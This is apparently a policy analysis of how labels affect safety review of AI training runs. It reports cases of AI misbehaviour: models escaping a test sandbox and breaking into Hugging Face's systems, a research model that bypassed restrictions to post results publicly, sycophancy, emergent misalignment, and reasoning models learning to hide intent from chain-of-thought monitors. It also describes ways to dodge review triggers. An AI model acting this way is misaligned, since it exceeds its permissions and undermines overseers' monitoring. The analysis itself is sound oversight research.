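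Pacchiardi and colleagues choose this formula because it adds up over successive changes, as long as each change moves a given capability in the same direction. If the developer divided the training into three equal parts, each would contribute 0.3, and the total would still be 0.9. An alternative that records only the largest change in any domain does not always add up. But the sum helps only if the regulator measures from the original model or adds the steps together, since no single step of 0.3 reaches the threshold.

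They also describe a more fine-grained measure, which compares the two versions' answers to individual questions. Two models can each get 80% of the questions right and still fail on different ones. The measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the agreement testers observe, and c_exp is the agreement they would expect from two independent models with the same accuracy. With four options per question and 80% accuracy, two such models would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is about 0.653. If the two versions actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71. A value of 1 would mean they always gave identical answers with full confidence.

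Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because breadth is what makes a model "general-purpose" in law. A model that improved at only a few specific tasks would not count as new. This is reasonable for their legal question, but it makes the measure a poor safety trigger on its own, since one of those tasks could be breaking into computer systems. They also acknowledge that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it for future work.

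Extensive testing after every modification would be expensive, so they also propose looking for shortcuts. Researchers would apply one method of altering models to several models at different settings and measure how far each model's profile moved. For example, they could compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and see how much performance each loses. If the settings predicted well how far the profiles moved, a regulator could set a threshold on the settings.

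Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this experiment but report no results from it. They also don't set a threshold for either measure, because they regard that as a policy choice. The evidence for the components is better. Other researchers have found that capability profiles help predict performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and that CAPA helps predict how far one model will favour another's answers when grading them. Neither finding shows how large a change should prompt a safety review. The European Commission (2025) says that the series of studies that includes this framework informed its guidelines, but the guidelines still rely on compute and the one-third rule.

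#### A threshold for a single behaviour

Ciaperoni and colleagues offer a simpler definition that can include propensities. They choose a behaviour, measure it before and after an intervention, and call the difference a behavioural shift if it exceeds a threshold set in advance. In their hypothetical example, a medical assistant should tell people with urgent symptoms to call for help. The original model does so 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises this to 90%, and a new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning lowers it to 20%. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second change is a shift.

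The shift in this example comes from a prompt, so a rule limited to training runs would miss it. The definition also compares each version only with the one just before it, so three successive drops of 9 points would take the assistant from 90% to 63% without any of them counting as a shift. As with capability profiles, a trigger based on this definition needs a fixed baseline, such as the last version that received a safety review.

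### The EU's test of "substantial modification"

The AI Act already applies a partly functional test to complete AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment. A change to such a system is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements
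- it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system

The definition does not specify how somebody must make the change. A new prompt that turned a general writing assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would change its purpose just as fine-tuning could. This probably weakens the prompting manoeuvre that Yew and colleagues describe.

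The test doesn't transfer easily to general-purpose models. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that these models have no "intended purpose", and that asking whether a change affects compliance doesn't help determine which duties apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the purpose and risk category of agentic systems can also be hard to identify. The test also applies only once a system is on the market or in service, so it would not cover a training run on an unreleased model, however drastically the run changed the model.

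### Small runs with wide effects

A trigger based on tools and networks would miss some of the runs that change behaviour most. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), which the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They fine-tuned several language models on coding answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to respond in toxic and harmful ways to general prompts unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

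Betley and colleagues also trained models on harmless data for comparison. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code that the training examples presented as educational. So insecure code can be harmful or harmless training data, depending on its context. A trigger that searched for insecure code would flag both insecure-code datasets, and one that relied on a dataset's title might flag neither.

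An experiment like this needs no terminal, no network and very little compute, so a review triggered by tool use would never examine it. A capability profile might hardly change either, because the model may not have become better or worse at anything. The same is true when an attacker continues a model's RL with a reward for helpfulness alone, which can remove the model's refusals without harming its capabilities. To catch either case, the developer has to test how the model behaves afterwards, including on subjects the training didn't cover.

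Figures that OpenAI published in September show that a model with stronger hacking skills can behave more safely in tests than a weaker one. Astra is much better than Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In separate attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

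These figures show that a more capable model can behave much better on a particular test, so a developer can't infer a change in behavior from a change in capability, or the reverse. They don't show what a small run can do, because the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should account for the models' awareness of evaluations.

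The size of the emergent misalignment effect depended on the model, and Betley and colleagues chose their data to look for problems. Most fine-tuning jobs use ordinary examples and probably don't produce the effect. The experiments are a good reason to give every fine-tuned model a short, broad behavioural test, but a weak reason to give every fine-tuning run a full safety review.

### Vague features

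Critics of function-based triggers can say that they replace one set of arguable terms with another. A terminal is clearly a tool, but it is less clear whether a calculator or a search over stored documents counts. A claim of "no network access" can also turn out to be wrong, as OpenAI's DNS incident showed. The Tribune reports that the agents in the July incident got out through a flaw in a proxy for an internal package registry, which supplied software to isolated machines.

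It can be unclear even what is being reviewed. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and examined more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents, and found the boundary between a model and a system ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds an interface and other components. On that definition, giving an existing model a terminal changes the system but not the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw a similar line and say tool access does not directly modify the underlying model.

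A company could give a model a terminal and truthfully report no change to the model. To close this gap, a change to either the model or its tools should trigger a review. The definitions can be practical. "Can the model run code that it has written?" is easier to answer than "Is this a significant update?" because it usually has a yes-or-no answer. Questions about rewards and behaviour will still need judgement.

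### Too many alarms

A more serious difficulty is that the features are common. Almost any run that trains a coding agent uses a terminal, so a trigger based on code execution would repeatedly flag nearly all of these runs. Behavioural tests add false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 20 behaviours with 100 prompts each, and the model's true rate of good behaviour is 90% for each. If the developer tests the same model twice, each behaviour has a little over a 1% chance of appearing to change by more than 10 percentage points. The chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is about one in four, assuming the results are independent.

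More prompts would help. With 400 for each behaviour, an apparent change of that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The developer could also repeat a surprising test before calling a review. Both measures take more compute, and neither helps with the runs that really do use terminals.

OpenAI's monitoring system handles the volume by starting with detectors that use few resources. These detectors examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more resource-intensive reviewers, along with a random 5% of the traffic that looked harmless, NDTV Profit reports. A function-based trigger could work the same way, with a short check for most runs and a full review for unusual combinations of features. Broad screening can still interrupt legitimate work by mistake. OpenAI warns Astra's users that its safeguards may do so, even when the work has no obvious connection to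 cybersecurity.

The AI Act has a rule that suggests another way to avoid repeated reviews. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider predetermined and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. A developer could likewise get approval for a series of similar runs, with agreed limits on tools, rewards and behaviour, and return for review only if a run exceeded them.

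How much this would save depends on how well the developer can predict a run's effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably bound in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. Limits on tools are easy to agree in advance because the developer chooses the tools, but limits on behaviour would have to rest on tests after each run. Nannini and colleagues are similarly strict about products, and think that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

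### Redesigning the run

A team can also change a run's features so that they don't trigger a review. If sessions longer than an hour trigger one, the team can end each session after 50 minutes and let the model leave notes for the next session. If a network connection triggers one, the model can write its requests to a file that another program sends. Or the team can have one model attempt tasks with tools, save the transcripts, and train a second model on them in a run that uses no tools.

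A rule can cover these arrangements by adding together sessions that share notes, counting every route from a model's output to the network, and treating the work of producing training examples as part of the run. Thinking of every arrangement in advance would be hard, but each of these redesigns takes engineering work and leaves traces in code and logs, whereas changing "new model" to "update" takes a few seconds.

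The rule should encourage some redesigns. A team that removes live internet access to avoid a review has probably made the run safer. This serves the rule's purpose, so it isn't avoision in Yew and colleagues' sense. Having the model write to a file that another program sends onwards defeats that purpose, because the model can still reach the outside world.

Behavioural measurements can be manipulated in a subtler way. If a team knows which 20 behaviours the trigger measures, it can train the model to keep those scores steady while other behaviour changes. The team may do this unintentionally, because fixing failed tests is normal work. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that the range of possible inputs to a language model is practically unbounded, so any finite benchmark can reveal only some of the symptoms of a change. Withholding some tests from the training team and writing new ones after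 the run would help. In its revised account of Astra's alignment tests, OpenAI clarified which ones it had constructed after training.

### Model M, feature by feature

Under this approach, all five descriptions of Model M's run would lead to the same form.

| Feature | What the developer would record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Completed coding tasks | Review if the model can alter the tests that judge its work |
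| Data | The tasks and their sources | Review if they include working attacks or similar material |
| Code and network | A terminal and network access | Review before the run starts |
| Time without supervision | The longest session between checks | Depends on the limit |
| Users | The developer's own staff | Another check before staff get access |
| Behavioural change | Unknown at the start | Tests at checkpoints and at the end |

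Splitting the work into three runs would still trigger a review, because each run would give the model a terminal and a network connection. Splitting could avoid only a review triggered by behavioural change, and measuring that change against a fixed baseline would prevent this.

OpenAI's August rule would be less certain to apply. It requires monitoring only if Model M is at least as capable as Sol. A run that starts with Model M slightly below that level would not be covered, even though the run is meant to make the model better at coding and the model might overtake Sol halfway through. The rule would work better if it used the highest capability the developer expects the model to reach during the run.

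The developer might respond by disconnecting the network and simulating the websites and services that the tasks require. This would remove a real danger from the training, so a reviewer should have less to examine. The terminal would still warrant review, as would the later decision to connect the finished model to the company's code repositories.

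## Whether labels have in fact let AI systems past review

Model M is invented, so it can only show how a label might keep a run away from reviewers. Six real cases from 2025 and 2026, five involving OpenAI and one involving Google, give some idea of whether this happens. In each, how the developer described a model or job, or how it read its own rules, affected what it had to do.

A developer may never test a model, or may test it and keep the results private. Never testing is a much bigger risk, but outsiders see no report in either case.

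### Two missing safety reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson explained to TechCrunch, in a statement AllSides quotes in part, that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model".

According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, OpenAI's fuller reason was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech).

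There is a decent argument for this, but it applies only to skills. If testers find that o3 can't give dangerous help with biology, a model weaker than o3 at the same tasks probably can't either, and a second report would add little. A weaker model can still be worse at following rules or easier to misuse. OpenAI also released o3 and o4-mini, with their safety report, two days after GPT-4.1, so at first customers had no safety report on the stronger models either.

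Kahn and Nolan also point out that without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were serious enough to hold it back. OpenAI advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though not enough to hold that model back. The improvement was large in at least one area. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports a gain of 21.4 percentage points over GPT-4o on a programming benchmark in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o when addressing customers and with o3 when explaining the missing report, and both comparisons were accurate.

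It's less clear that OpenAI broke a promise. When CyberScoop asked about the policy for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson cited the company's new Preparedness Framework and a 2023 post that gave priority in safety testing to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which GPT-4.1 was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the narrower complaint that OpenAI, in the framework it revised the same week, had backed off an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and he thought it better to remove a commitment than to ignore it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the change.

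Outsiders then tested GPT-4.1 themselves. SplxAI, a company that sells adversarial testing, built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases, CyberScoop reports. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse when given the instructions that had worked for GPT-4o. This comparison favours the older model, since the instructions were written for it, and OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. SplxAI found that adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions didn't fix the problem. Rewriting the instructions from scratch gave better results but took four to five hours, which many businesses wouldn't spend. *GPT 4.1*, an encyclopaedia article, adds that a team led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans independently found evidence that the model could be more misaligned than GPT-4o.

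Neither finding suggests that GPT-4.1 could help someone cause a catastrophe, so they don't refute the claim that it wasn't a frontier model. But they show that a model below the frontier can have safety problems its customers would want to know about. OpenAI skipped the public report, and nobody outside the company could tell how much testing it had also skipped, if any.

By contrast, the model Google had released a few weeks earlier was plainly at the frontier. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 as the first release of "our most intelligent AI model" and reported that it led a widely used public ranking by a significant margin. Google did not publish a model card, roughly its equivalent of a system card, that day. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days later. By then Google was calling the model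 a "preview", and in May it updated the card to cover the experimental version as well.

The relevant duties were voluntary pledges. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three sets, made at the White House in 2023, through the G7 later that year, and at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the White House, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The Seoul pledge let a company withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but Nolan and Kahn mention no exception for experimental models. Google didn't answer when they asked whether it had submitted the model to British or American government testers, as it had done in Britain with earlier Gemini models.

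Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming". It later said it was inaccurate to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments. In the model card, Google says it publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability, and promises a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Under this approach, the release stage determines when the public gets the details, even though people can already use the model.

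Within days of the launch, thezvi remarked in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that the release was rather widespread for something marked "experimental". Google also made the model widely available to American college students. According to Kahn and Nolan, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the model card was late and short either because Google hadn't finished its safety testing or because it now held back results until a model reached all users. The first explanation would mean that Google had released an incompletely tested model under the label, while the second would mean only that the label had delayed publication of the results. Google's statement supports the second, but the six-page card lacked the detail to confirm it.

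Reports can also be late for reasons unrelated to labels. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research weeks after the product's first release. Companies in a hurry may finish the model before the document.

### The update that passed its review

Gemini eventually got a public card, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would not have got one, because OpenAI regarded it as routine. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after the model became noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

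OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the review that such an update received. Staff ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, the company compared the model with the existing one in a trial with a small number of ordinary users.

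Some parts of OpenAI's review process depended on labels. The company checked for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, in "potentially frontier" models. It reserved internal and external red-teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and published system cards for "big new launches". An update to GPT-4o's personality probably got none of these.

Tests for dangers such as bioweapons knowledge probably wouldn't have helped, because they don't reveal whether a model agrees with people too much. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It did review the update, and some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

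The label had more effect on what people expected. OpenAI thought the changes would be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A slight change in tone has a large effect across that many users, even if the model has learned nothing new.

The technical changes weren't all slight. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A trigger based on what a run rewards would have flagged the new signal however small the update seemed, though reviewers would still have needed a test for sycophancy.

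Afterwards OpenAI promised to:

- treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence
- add sycophancy tests to its deployment process
- explain the known limitations of incremental updates as well as major ones
- let some interested users try certain models early, in an optional "alpha" phase

It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", a fairly direct admission that an update's size had been a poor guide to how much attention it needed.

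### A condition added to a rule

In the next case, OpenAI treated a model as dangerous enough to trigger extra safeguards, then argued that one set of them didn't apply. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was a precaution. The model had passed the alert scores on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company couldn't rule out that it had reached the High level.

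The Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment before staff could use a model with High cyber capability internally. These safeguards protect against actions by the model itself, such as sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

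The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said the model had completed the full review process and the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement on autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and said he didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rule had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

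OpenAI's position is hard to defend because it handled doubt inconsistently. It couldn't show that the model was below High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It also had little evidence about long-range autonomy, because it had no robust tests and relied on proxies such as a benchmark of terminal tasks, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to do less. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

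The system card contains evidence on both sides. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in simulated attacks on computer networks, against about 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw that it was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, and OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's Codex sessions suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

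That monitoring was the main protection in place, and it looked at sessions only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a full set of internal safeguards would have to. So OpenAI had tested the model and published the results at length, but it had not put the stronger protection in place.

The complaint has no publicly known outcome, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. There is also no proof of intent. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation itself, which suggests the company wasn't trying to hide it, but the disclosure came in the document that accompanied the launch, when an objection could no longer delay the release.

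OpenAI and the Midas Project were arguing again by September. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a report by Fortune, describes the group's allegations that OpenAI broke AI law with GPT-5.6 and Astra. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promises a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, and the group could find no such levels in the system cards for these models. OpenAI had assessed them under its Preparedness Framework instead, and denied breaking the law. The choice of framework matters because the newer one lists loss of control as its own category, while the older one, according to the group, has no separate assessment for it. When a company has two frameworks, there can be a dispute about which one governs the report even if everyone agrees on what the model is.

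### Two failures inside the company

Customers never used the models in the two remaining cases, at least not in the form that caused trouble. The first case involves the long-running model that staff used for research, including the disproof in May 2026 of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI disclosed the model's failures on 20 July. In one, employees had told the model to share some benchmark results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and published the results, bypassing restrictions that should have stopped it.

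The "internal" label didn't exempt this model from testing, but OpenAI's existing tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods. The more important misjudgement was to test it like an ordinary model when its main new feature was how long it could work alone. A trigger based on unsupervised working time might have prompted OpenAI to write longer tests first.

Limited access did help, because OpenAI could withdraw the model while only a small group was using it. Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. These are the company's own results, from a small set of cases.

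The label had a clearer effect on what the public knew. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. It had no legal duty to tell the public sooner. SB 53 requires companies to send summaries of risks from internal use to a state office, normally every three months, but they are sent privately and the law doesn't specify what they must contain. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but that provision was dropped after companies objected.

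The other incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI connected it to its own work.

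"Evaluation" accurately described the job's purpose, but not its combination of highly capable models, weakened safeguards and tools for attacking computers. Evaluations were also outside OpenAI's monitoring priorities at the time, although someone may still have been monitoring this one or have reviewed it before it started. OpenAI concluded from the incident that it needed stronger monitoring during internal testing.

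The word also mattered in law. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it mainly covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED reports that it expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The exclusion presumably exists so that companies can look for dangerous behaviour without having to report every instance they find. That reason is much weaker when the behaviour reaches another company's servers. Adler compared the incident to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight.

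Critics then asked whether the models had already reached OpenAI's Critical level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought they had, on a plain reading of the framework. Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI, which called the incident unprecedented but didn't answer directly.

California's November 2026 lawsuit goes further than any earlier complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also points to the reports and stronger safeguards that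 followed the incident.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is suing for unfair competition, which includes misleading statements about safety, and for public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to show that anyone called the job an evaluation to avoid scrutiny. If the state proves its case, OpenAI will have been reckless or dishonest about safety, which is serious but doesn't establish relabelling. No court has ruled on the allegations.

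### Sorting the six cases

Three of the six cases are disputes about what a word or a rule means. The other three look like honest misclassification, in which the developer used a category that seemed right and underestimated what it contained. None of the six is a proven case of deliberate relabelling.

| Case | Best description on the public evidence | Would a different label have changed much? |
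|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Disputed reading of "frontier" | Yes, OpenAI would probably have published a system card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disputed reading of when a public release needs a report | Perhaps an earlier and longer report |
| GPT-4o update | Honest misclassification of a "subtle" update | More publicity, but probably the same launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reading of a condition in the framework | Yes, the model would have needed stronger internal safeguards |
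| Long-running model | Honest misclassification, with tests meant for a different kind of model | Earlier disclosure if the model had been public; better tests only if the label had mentioned long tasks |
| Hugging Face incident | Honest misclassification of the risk in an evaluation, unless California proves otherwise | Probably closer monitoring, and possibly a report to the state |

The judgement about the GPT-4o update is the firmest, because OpenAI had little to gain from releasing a model it would have to withdraw within days, and it described its own mistakes in detail. GPT-4.1 comes closest to deliberate relabelling. OpenAI had published reports on earlier fine-tuned models, it stopped in the week it revised its framework, and the standard it cited excluded the model it was selling. This might even count as avoision in Yew and colleagues' sense, which needs no proof of motive. But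 the case would fail if the rule was never meant to produce reports on models below the frontier. OpenAI also presumably saved little money by not publishing one report.

The cases also don't show that a label got a model out of testing altogether. Google and OpenAI described tests they had run in every case except GPT-4.1, for which no public evidence shows whether tests were run. The labels mostly affected whether the public saw the results, which safeguards followed, and how closely anyone watched. This record supports the claim that a developer's choice of category can have real consequences, even when nobody can show that the developer chose it for that reason. It does not support critics' stronger claim that companies have avoided safety testing by renaming what they do.

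In all three disputed cases, the company interpreted the uncertain term in the way that required less of it, and announced the interpretation when the model was already released or about to be. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Critics are also unlikely to complain when a company chooses the stricter interpretation, so a list of disputes would omit those cases. OpenAI chose the stricter interpretation for the cyber level of GPT-5.3-Codex, and that attracted much less attention than the note about autonomy.

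### How the cases came to light

Outsiders would see no sign of a successful relabelling, so it matters how these six cases became known. People expected reports on GPT-4.1 and Gemini and noticed when they were missing. Users noticed the sycophancy. OpenAI published its reading of the framework in a system card and disclosed the long-running model's failures itself. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

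No regulator discovered any of the six cases by checking how a company had classified its work. Each case came to light because the model was public, someone was harmed or the company was willing to talk. An internal run labelled to avoid review would not come to light in any of these ways if it harmed no one and its developer kept quiet.

The public record can give a badly distorted picture of where relabelling happens. Suppose that developers relabelled 10 public releases and 90 internal runs, and that outsiders noticed half of the releases and 1% of the internal runs. The record would then contain about five releases and one internal run, and you might conclude that relabelling was mainly a problem with product launches, even though nine-tenths of it involved internal runs. These numbers are made up, but outsiders probably do notice a larger share of relabelled releases than of relabelled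 internal runs.

OpenAI accounts for five of the six cases. It may be unusually careless with its categories, or it may release more, publish more about its mistakes, or have more critics reading its documents. KQED found in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and noted that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean they had had none. The number of known cases depends partly on what developers disclose, so a developer that admits its errors can look worse than one that hides them.

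The sample can also mislead in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how many updates, experiments and evaluations developers have classified correctly. Six disputes in about 16 months could be a rather good record if there were thousands, or a very poor one if most of the important runs never reached anyone who would question the label. No one can calculate an error rate without a list of all the runs and the descriptions their teams gave them.

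Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A manager's message suggesting the word "update" because a "new model" would need a review would show intent, as would a form that a team changed after learning what the first version required. California's lawsuit could make such records public, although it concerns how testing was conducted more than the choice of words. A run like Model M's has no customers or accident that would reveal it, so a researcher would have to know that the run existed before asking to see the form.

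## Whether what a run does can be known in time and checked

Suppose a reviewer does see the form for Model M's run, which lists a terminal, a network connection and a reward for completed coding tasks. Critics of function-based triggers would ask how the reviewer knows that the run will match the form, and whether anyone could spot a mismatch before it did harm. These questions are harder for someone outside the company to answer, because the developer controls nearly all the evidence.

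### Before the run

Four kinds of record exist before a run starts. The configuration lists the starting model, the machines and the tools. The permissions determine which files, passwords and networks the job can reach. A data list gives the sources of the tasks or examples, and the reward code turns each attempt into a score. From these records, a reviewer can establish most of what a function-based trigger depends on. They are also the only evidence available early enough for a review to prevent any harm the run might do.

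The reviewer needs these records for every job, including the ones nobody mentions. OpenAI's Control Room helps because a research job needs an identifier to get output from a model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company also checks continuously for models running outside the system. Without that check, a team could avoid describing a job by not registering it.

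A configuration can still misstate how isolated a job is, as the DNS incident in September showed. After the July incident, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its training environments and the outside world but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then used a large amount of compute to have AI agents attack those environments. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost every remaining service that gave them limited internet access.

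Reviewers could require this kind of attack before relying on a claim of isolation. The attack would reveal only the flaws that the attacking models can find, and the model in training may be better at finding flaws than they are.

### The graders that read the reasoning

Reward code can also do something its designers didn't intend. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often state their plans openly, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". Penalising such thoughts didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and it taught the models to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against applying strong training pressure to the CoT of frontier reasoning models.

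In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally applied some of this pressure itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. In RL for several recent models, OpenAI had used graders, language models that read a transcript and produce a score that feeds into the reward. Some graders had access to the CoT. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automated detector for such training and scanned its earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had been used on 1.5% of trajectories (recorded attempts at a task). The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

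A researcher filling in a form for one of these runs could have honestly written that the reward was not based on the model's reasoning. A rule requiring review of any run that rewards reasoning would not have applied, even though it was written to address this danger.

Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed long enough to affect Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic found and reported that error, but doing so didn't lead it to find the larger one in time.

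#### How much the mistake mattered

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It found no easily measured difference in the rewards when graders could see the CoT. A "monitorability score", which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score. It didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

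Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He also gave roughly a 3% chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

Here is how that could happen without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those. The model gradually learns not to mention the goal, while the rest of its reasoning stays the same. The penalised trajectories would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. (The review puts the share ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

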